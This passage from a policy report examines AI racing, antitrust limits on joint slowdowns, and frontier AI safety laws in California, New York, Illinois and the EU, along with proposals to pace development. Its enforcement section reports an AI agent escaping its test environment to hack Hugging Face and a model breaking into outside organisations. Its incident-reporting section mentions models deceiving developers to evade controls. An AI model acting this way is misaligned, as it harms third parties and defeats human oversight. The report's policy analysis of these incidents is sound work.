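Other differences make the AI case harder. A chemical company that spends money on cleaner pipes doesn't risk losing the whole market to a rival that skips them, whereas an AI developer that delays a model might. No public register shows how carefully developers test or guard their models, so nobody could study the Accord's signatories the way King and Lenox studied chemical companies. Their result mostly concerns agreements without audits or penalties, so it applies quite directly to the 2023 and Seoul commitments, and less directly to the Accord, which requires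 an outside assessor. The chemical association also made independent certification compulsory for members in the 2000s.

### Why antitrust law makes a joint slowdown risky

Voluntary agreements can also raise antitrust problems, even if every company keeps its word. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If several AI companies agreed to delay their next models, customers would get less and wait longer for it. This would look to an antitrust lawyer like an agreement to restrict output, which courts usually treat as harshly as price-fixing.

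The companies would argue that they were acting for safety, a defence with a poor record. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that price competition would lead engineers to do shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments should be made to Congress. Developers who say that competition forces them to be careless make almost the same argument.

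The courts have good reason to be suspicious. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay the development of equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. An agreement to slow a technology down can just as easily slow down its safety features, and the companies involved will not always disclose which they intend.

Most joint work on safety carries far less antitrust risk than an agreement to delay. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the same reasoning should cover a warning that a particular trick gets past a model's filters. But the kinds of cooperation with the least legal risk also do the least to reduce racing.

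| Joint act | Likely antitrust risk | Effect on racing |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about attacks, flaws and safety methods | Low, if it leaves out prices and plans | Makes models safer but doesn't slow anyone |
| Agreeing on common tests or audit standards | Fairly low, unless the standard shuts out smaller rivals | Helps developers verify one another's precautions |
| Telling rivals about training plans or release dates | High | Lets developers see that nobody is secretly pulling ahead |
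| Agreeing to delay training or release | Highest | Slows the race directly |

In the models of conditional restraint, companies hold back only if they can see how far their rivals have got, but antitrust lawyers would tell them not to exchange that kind of information. An outside evaluator who saw each company's plans and reported only whether it was complying could reduce this problem, though the agreement to delay could itself still raise antitrust concerns.

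A president's approval does not necessarily protect an agreement from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court said this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the officials to grant it. Trump's signature on the Accord would therefore be weak protection if the companies used their regular meetings to coordinate release dates. The Accord's terms look much safer, since each company builds its own controls and stays free to go as fast as it likes.

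In mid-September 2026, Huamani and Chan reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both agreed in public that AI development needed to slow down. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

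The antitrust claim looks weak because, since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to offer facts that suggest a real agreement, and rivals who merely say similar things in public haven't necessarily made one. But plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Even a small chance of losing could make lawyers for a company with many millions of subscribers very cautious, so the suit may discourage cooperation even if it fails.

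One remedy is a formal antitrust exemption for safety agreements. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits to development. The two requests are consistent if a company fears being the only one to slow down. But a company that just wanted less competition would ask for the same permission, so the request is weak evidence of motive.

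Clearer antitrust guidance would be a smaller step than a formal exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) explains that the FTC and the Justice Department are rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000. In November, the Chamber, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers to a question about AI. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make companies more confident about sharing test results or building common standards. It could do little for a joint pause, because the agencies can promise not to sue but can't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

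A legal duty avoids most of the antitrust risk of a voluntary agreement. If Congress orders every developer to meet a standard or wait, the companies that comply haven't agreed on anything with one another. They can also lobby for the law together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that joint petitioning of the government is generally exempt from the Sherman Act. Some of the risk would return if the law let the industry write its own limits without close official supervision.

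### What agreements do better than laws

The best argument for voluntary agreements is that they are quick. The six companies and the White House announced and signed the Accord in a single day, the same day that an AI bill failed in the Senate. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked on. If dangerous systems may arrive within a year or two, even weak controls now could be worth more than strong ones later.

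Voluntary agreements are also easier to revise than statutes. Johnson said that technological progress and the lack of a consensus had "rendered obsolete" the legislative proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. A statute based on those proposals would have needed amending almost at once. Companies that meet regularly can change a standard when they see that it no longer fits, but they can also weaken it just as quickly. Flexibility is most useful for technical details, such as which tests to run, and most dangerous for deciding when to stop.

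A third advantage is that an agreement can serve as a trial for a law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono welcomes the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded, federally overseen standards body that would test models before release. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that under his plan, voluntary reviews could eventually become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems.

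A voluntary agreement is useful as a trial for legislation only if outsiders can see the results. The Seoul commitments met this condition because the frameworks were public. Researchers could grade them, companies could copy one another, and legislators could find out what developers already considered feasible before writing it into law. The Accord is less useful as a trial. If its auditors report only to company boards, Congress may learn very little about which controls failed or what they cost.

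A voluntary agreement could also end up replacing the law it was supposed to prepare for. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" will reduce the harm. Governments may feel less pressure to pursue any of these once developers have signed an agreement.

Whether self-regulation works may depend on the threat of legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, took membership in environmental groups as a sign of how likely a state was to pass stricter laws, and found that American companies cut their toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to such groups. This suggests that companies regulate themselves partly to prevent legislation, and do so more when it seems likely. The Accord's signatories faced less of a threat, since the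 president who signed it with them opposed federal legislation.

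## Laws that already require safety frameworks

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have already passed laws that require the largest AI developers to manage catastrophic risks and describe in writing how they do it.

### How company policies became law

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* (2024) describes RSPs as "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but as a prototype for it". By then Anthropic had followed its own policy for a year. It was convinced that developers could comply with such a policy and still compete, but it admitted that outsiders could not verify whether any company was complying.

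Anthropic wanted a law to do two main things. It should require every developer to publish its capability thresholds, the matching safeguards and its test results, with some way of checking that these statements were accurate. It should also push developers towards good policies, because otherwise "companies could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". For example, a regulator could name the threats every policy must address or set the standards it must meet. American states have adopted most of the disclosure and checking rules but very little that would push developers towards good policies.

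California was the first to require safety frameworks by law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. He signed its successor on 29 September 2025, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). According to the enacted text, available as GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but not all of them reported enough. The law therefore requires a framework covering ten subjects, most of which also appear in RSPs. They include capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally.

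Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law does not require them. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and let developers send their assessments of internal models to the state confidentially instead of publishing them.

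New York's RAISE Act was weakened more. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, argued that companies were undercutting one another on safety and that only an enforceable minimum would stop them. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release models that their own tests found to carry an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to Bores's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, no longer bans such releases. It closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment also cut the maximum fines by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE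 Act* explains.

Bores's best evidence was New York's experience with cybersecurity. The state requires companies that hold consumer data to take reasonable security measures, the attorney general has won cases against companies that didn't, and Wall Street firms have not left. But "reasonable security" is a substantive standard that courts can apply regardless of a company's own policy. The amended RAISE Act has no equivalent for AI models, so the comparison supports the bill Bores was defending better than it supports the law New York now has.

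### What the four laws require

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. This section describes the four laws as they stood in early December 2026.

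| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
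| Safety framework | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one | Assess and reduce systemic risks; Code signatories write a framework and give it to the AI Office |
| At release | Publish a report that summarises risk assessments | Same as California | Same as California | Code signatories send a model report to the AI Office |
| Internal use | Send the state a risk summary, normally every three months | Same as California | Same as California | The Code covers it; the Act's reach is in dispute |
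| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year | No, but the AI Office can test models |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general, with the state emergency agency | European Commission, through its AI Office |
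| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The three states share a definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three require the developer to tell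 the authorities within 24 hours.

In 2026 the EU also passed amendments called the AI Omnibus. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Those rules mostly cover uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

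### Who decides how safe a model must be

In the three American states, the developer decides whether its framework includes a promise to pause. Suppose the company training Heron has written that it will stop at the biological weapons threshold until its security is ready. SB 53 requires it to keep that promise, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it doesn't. But the company can also delete the promise, and it then has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, so rivals might not learn of the change for a month.

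None of the three laws lets a state stop a developer from training or releasing a model because it is dangerous. New York and Illinois do bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the administrative costs. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

New York could tighten its rules without another statute. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates an office that can write regulations and consider extra reporting or publication requirements. These powers would let the office ask for much more detail, but they seem unlikely to let it order a pause.

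Even so, the state laws may make developers' statements more credible. All three forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks and report a danger or a violation. A developer willing to be careful as long as its rivals are therefore has somewhat more reason to believe what they publish. Because the reports on internal models are confidential, they can neither reassure rivals nor alarm them.

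Illinois goes further with its audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that auditors have access to unredacted documents, have no financial interest in the developer, and receive pay that doesn't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Auditors under the White House Accord report to the company's board, so rivals and legislators will learn more from an Illinois audit.

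But an auditor in Illinois checks whether a company followed the law and its own framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A developer with a weak framework could pass every year, just as it could under the Accord.

The EU has gone furthest towards a substantive rule. The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a company can't remove this duty by rewriting its policy. Developers that sign the Code define an acceptable level of risk and commit to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks are below that level. On paper this is close to a mandatory RSP with a strict pause. The company still proposes its own limits, but the AI Office can find them inadequate.

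The AI Office also has a power that the states lack. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can ask for access to a model to test it, require measures to reduce risks, and make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU can therefore keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it has no comparable power to halt training in California, and a developer could keep using the model internally or selling it elsewhere.

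The Act is weak on what a developer does with a model before releasing it. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis in Chinese, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This would be a serious gap if the greatest danger comes from AI that automates research inside a company. The Commission expects developers to notify it while they are still building one of the most advanced models, and the Code covers a model's whole life, but a duty to notify is much weaker than a power to stop development. The American laws are clearer here because they explicitly require regular reports on internal use, although officials who receive an alarming report can't order the company to act on it.

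The fines differ even more than the duties. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the European fine of 3 percent is $1.5 billion, or 500 times the largest fine per violation in New York or Illinois. In the simple race game, the expected penalty had to be about half the prize when developers had little fear for themselves. A fine of $3 million is two millionths of Anthropic's November valuation, and even a thousand violations, if a court counted them separately, would come to 0.2 percent. The European fine is large enough to affect a decision about a single model, but probably not a decision that could determine who wins the race.

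### "Trust but verify"

The experts who advised Newsom called California's approach "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their models, so the state lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the evidence. Public bodies then check what the companies disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, presents this as a way out of a dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence for later laws.

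This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it also suggests that SB 53 was never meant to control the race. A law designed to find out which safeguards work can't yet require them, and developers can go as fast as they like in the meantime.

California's SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit or give officials access to the models. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and the summaries about internal models, therefore has to rely largely on what developers choose to tell it. Ziosi and colleagues think the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

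The report also calls on California to make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. The statute's definition of an incident may be too narrow for that. If a model breaks into another company's computers, the developer has to report it only if somebody dies or is injured, if the damage reaches the catastrophic level, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A company could therefore see a serious warning sign in its own laboratory and argue that it had no duty to report it. New York and Illinois set shorter reporting deadlines but copied the definition, so their laws have the same problem.

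Recursive self-improvement is the hardest problem the report raises. An annual framework review is slow if AI systems are doing the research and capabilities change in weeks. Three months between reports on internal use may also be too long, and the statute lets the developer propose another reasonable schedule. To intervene, a state would need current information about unreleased models and the authority to act on it.

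Ziosi and colleagues still consider SB 53 a critical first step. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI, which is relevant to the group's favourable view of a law that both companies find acceptable. But their criticisms are consistent with the statute's text, and another member now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which would have to make some of the fixes.

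### Enforcement so far

The EU was the first to use its powers. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and focused on systemic risk.

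In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to that summer's break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into three outside organisations without permission. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

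The requests tested the Act's weak point almost immediately. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. If the models were still in development, a company could argue that its duties had not yet begun. The Commission can do little about models that developers don't release until it wins this argument.

A request for information is also the mildest of the Commission's powers. The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses formal powers if those aren't enough. As far as is publicly known, it has not yet fined a developer of a general-purpose model or ordered one off the market. It may lack the staff for many difficult cases. In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least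 160 people for supervising these models by 2030.

The main case in the United States is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The claim of inadequate safeguards goes beyond what SB 53 regulates. That law makes a company liable for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of its own framework, but not merely for having a poor framework.

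SB 53 leaves developers' duties under other laws in place, so California can also rely on older laws against negligence and unfair business practices. A court applying those laws could set a minimum standard of care for every developer, which the legislature had declined to do. But that would take years, and judges would rule after the harm had happened. The case is only a few weeks old, and California does not appear to have won any penalties under SB 53.

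### Have these laws slowed anyone down?

There is no good evidence that any of the four laws has made a developer train or release models more slowly. Two have not taken effect, and the Commission has had its powers for only four months. SB 53 has been in force for most of a year, but nobody knows how fast California's developers would have moved without it.

In the clearest case, the law made a company's change to its safety framework more visible but no harder to make. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It published the new policy with its reasons, as the statute requires when a company changes its framework.

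The law may have given developers a reason to promise less. Before 2026, a company that broke its own policy risked embarrassment, but now it also risks a fine and a lawsuit. It can reduce that risk by making its framework vaguer. Anthropic did not give this as a reason for its change, and a $1 million fine would have been too small to matter much to it. But the incentive to be vague would grow if a state raised its fines and still let companies write their own rules, so high penalties work better when someone other than the company sets the standard.

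European regulators have used data protection law to delay AI products. Italy's privacy authority got OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023, and Google postponed launching its Bard chatbot in the EU that year after the Irish regulator asked for more information. Developers take a regulator seriously if it can keep them out of a market. These interventions delayed access for Europeans, but there is little sign that they slowed research in California. A power to withdraw models could have the same limited effect unless the lost sales were large enough to change a company's plans.

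No statute in the table required Anthropic's voluntary pause on new releases in November 2026, and none would stop the company from ending it.

### One national rule or a floor that states can raise

Whether the state laws survive depends on preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same subject. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes his aim of avoiding "50 discordant State ones". Illinois passed its law anyway. Governor JB Pritzker, quoted in the Daily Herald, said Congress and the president should pass something similar, but that many of them were "captive to special interests".

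Supporters of a single national rule don't all want a weak one. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that federal legislation would be ideal because it would be uniform, could draw on the government's knowledge of bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and would strengthen the United States in negotiations with other countries. It saw state laws as a fallback if Congress was too slow, and accepted that a federal law could replace them. A national rule would also suit a pause shared by all developers, because it would require them to stop under the same conditions.

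The other camp wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. If Congress passed a weak law that overrode state laws, all developers would follow the same rule, but it wouldn't restrain any of them, and no state could strengthen it. A federal minimum lets states act when Congress doesn't. Illinois, for example, added audits within a year of SB 53, and other states can see whether they work before copying them.

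The threat of 50 conflicting state rules has not materialised for frontier developers. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois followed it closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reports for Capitol News Illinois. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, instead call the result an emerging patchwork. But for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, complying with three similar laws is a minor burden that is unlikely to decide who leads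 the race.

States have therefore made one standard apply to nearly every large American developer without Congress. They did so partly by weakening requirements, since New York gave up its ban on unsafe releases to match California. As a remedy for racing, these laws are limited more by the lack of any requirement that would make a developer wait than by a lack of uniformity.

California and New York can also let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. Illinois allows this for every requirement in its act, but only if the federal rule also requires equivalent independent audits. These provisions are a possible compromise because a company could follow one national rule, and Congress could not use that rule to lower the standard without explicitly overriding the states.

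Congress has not overridden the state laws, and an executive order can't do so by itself. Until Congress acts, the administration has to persuade a court that a state has exceeded its powers. One likely argument is that a state may not regulate business across the whole country. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California set welfare standards for pork sold there even though farmers raise most of the pigs elsewhere. Unless a court or Congress steps in, New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's will take effect on 1 January 2027.

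## Proposed rules that would limit the pace of development

Soon after the first responsible scaling policies (RSPs) appeared in 2023, people worried about AI risk disagreed over whether they would slow AI development. Paul Christiano, who had contributed much of the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that good RSPs made a pause more likely, because a developer that couldn't get its safeguards ready in time would have to stop. He did not see them as a substitute for regulation, since he expected that some developers would never adopt them and that oversight of the rest would be inadequate. Akash Wasil, who works on AI policy, argued that RSPs let companies keep racing.

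Each side could be right about a different policy. A policy with low thresholds and demanding safeguards will probably require the developer to stop at some point, so it works as a conditional pause. A policy is closer to a permit if its thresholds are high or the developer interprets its own tests generously. The dispute therefore depended on whether the thresholds and safeguards were strict enough to stop any developer, which nobody could check in 2023.

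Events since then favour Wasil's view of companies and Christiano's view of legislators. As far as is publicly known, no frontier developer has stopped training because a model crossed a threshold in its policy, and Anthropic removed its promise to pause before the promise ever constrained it. But three American states and the European Union have based laws on these policies. The states copied the documents but left out the duty to stop. In autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into computer systems that summer, several people and groups proposed federal rules that might add that duty.

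### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for pacing AI development rather than halting it. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can do both, and he believes that studying them for an extra year or two, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is reasonable for alignment experiments, but less so for other work that takes time. For example, he also wants time for public deliberation, which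 would have been useful in 2023 too.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the plan within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented.

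On 30 November Amodei followed this with five principles for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What a developer would have to do | What it would add to the American state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Ties assessments to the start of training and of internal use |
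| Testing and auditing | Let the government or licensed third parties test its models | Power to block a release or internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access | A permanent outside presence in the company |
| Speed limit | Wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one | A delay even when no test has found a problem |
| Pacing the frontier | Match gains in capability with gains in safety and security | A duty to stop training or deployment if it falls behind |

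The last principle is close to a mandatory RSP with a strict pause. Applying it would require deciding which gains in safety "match" a given gain in capability, but the two have no common unit. A legislature would probably have to list the safeguards required at each level of capability, as RSPs do.

The power to block internal training would be the largest change, since none of the state laws gives an official anything like it.

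Amodei wants the federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He also says that a company that obeys the law should still be open to lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points, and adds that liability alone isn't enough because companies' incentives differ from the public's. In 2024, Anthropic accepted that a federal law could replace state ones. By June 2026, it was saying in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency is no longer sufficient and that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework Anthropic was proposing.

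### OpenAI's request and the Senate's bills

OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules three days before Amodei's first essay. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the company wanted Congress to create common protocols for testing and independent assessment, strengthen cybersecurity requirements and clarify the rules on reporting incidents. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor their models for misalignment, give prompt written notice if one got around security controls, and pass alignment evaluations before deploying a model.

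That last requirement could hold a model back. But if "deployment" means public release, OpenAI could still do its own research with a model that had not passed. The company also backed four California bills, two of which Governor Newsom signed that week. It called its approach "reverse federalism", in which states build a national baseline that Congress can later write into federal law.

A week later, a coalition of 20 advocacy groups and a few individuals, including Alex Bores, wrote to Senate leaders. They mainly asked for government, rather than AI companies, to set binding standards for advanced AI. They also wanted compulsory independent audits, examination of models before both internal and external deployment, and freedom for states to go beyond the federal minimum. Government standards would address the objection that a company can comply with a weak framework it wrote for itself.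 But a government can also write weak standards, and the letter did not specify how strict they should be or propose a limit on the speed of development.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 on 29 September, the day of the White House Accord. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill's main clauses. An AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before releasing it. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. All three states set deadlines shorter than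 30 days for the incidents their laws cover.

Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching the biggest share sales in history would regulate themselves if doing so hurt their share price.

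One objection was enough to block the bill, so the result is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for it. Not all Republicans opposed mandatory rules, and Josh Hawley called that day for compulsory testing before deployment. The stalled negotiations are a better sign of how hard it is to pass a law. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that two weeks earlier, negotiators had wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner promised to keep pushing his own bill.

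Cruz's preference for judges matters for any rule about pace because a court can take months to decide whether a model is safe enough. If the developer has to hold the model back until then, the case itself causes a long pause. If the developer can carry on, it may build the next model before the court rules.

### Delaying a release and delaying research

Warner's 45-day wait and the wait in Amodei's fourth principle, for which he suggests 60 to 90 days, would affect the pace of development very differently. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months. If it has to wait 45 days before each release, customers get every model 45 days later. But the developer can use the model in the meantime to help build the next one, so it still finishes one every six months. The rule might not delay releases at all if the developer would have spent those 45 days testing the model anyway.

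If a rule makes developers wait before using each new model for research, the delays can add up over successive models. Anthropic has adopted a short version of this rule as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable, but can use it for safety and security work.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this offer almost indescribably inadequate. He had already compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. In criticising the 14-day wait, he assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. That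 number is hypothetical, but it is useful for comparing the two versions of the rule.

| Wait before research use | Most generations possible in a year | Longest total delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | 26 | 12 weeks |
| 60 days (proposed for the law) | 6 | About 12 months |
| 90 days (proposed for the law) | 4 | About 18 months |

Amodei's proposed law could therefore delay development by roughly the year or two that he says would greatly reduce the risk, while Anthropic's own rule falls far short of that. Because the rule limits the number of generations per year, it restricts a developer more as research gets faster. A 60-day wait adds at most a third to a six-month cycle but could double a two-month one.

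The real delay would be shorter than the table shows, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. The rule also limits how often a developer can take steps but not their size, so a developer might save up improvements for fewer, larger jumps in capability. Safety researchers would then have less chance to study the stages in between.

### What would start and end a wait

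To limit the pace of development, officials need a measure of pace, a trigger, someone with authority to decide whether a developer has reached it, and a rule for resuming. A waiting period makes pace easier to measure, since anyone can count days, but someone still has to decide which models are "significantly more capable" and therefore trigger it. A developer could try to avoid the wait by releasing a series of small updates, none of them significant by itself. It could also train one model continuously and argue that the waiting period had never begun because training had never finished.

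The trigger also needs a point of comparison, and the choice could change the incentive to race. Suppose company A finishes a model 60 days before company B finishes an equally good one, and a company must wait 75 days before using a model that meets the trigger for research. If the law compares each model with that company's previous one, both have to wait. A can start using its model on day 75 and B on day 135, so A keeps its 60-day lead. But if the law compares each model with the best in the industry, only A has to wait, and B can start on day 60, 15 days before A.

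Unlike a safety floor, the second version takes away much of the reward for arriving first. But it would help a careless follower as much as a careful one, and it would give A a strong reason to hide how good its model was. A legislature worried about careless followers would do better to make everyone wait.

Amodei's second principle would let the government, or testers it licenses, block models, and Warner's bill would let a board set standards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the pace to the industry because competition for market share and investors has produced the race, and Amodei's own company was winning it. Others go further and say that the leading companies want such rules for their own benefit. Whoever decides will have to be quick, because if a dispute about the trigger outlasts the waiting period, the decision will make no difference unless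 the developer has to hold back until the dispute is settled.

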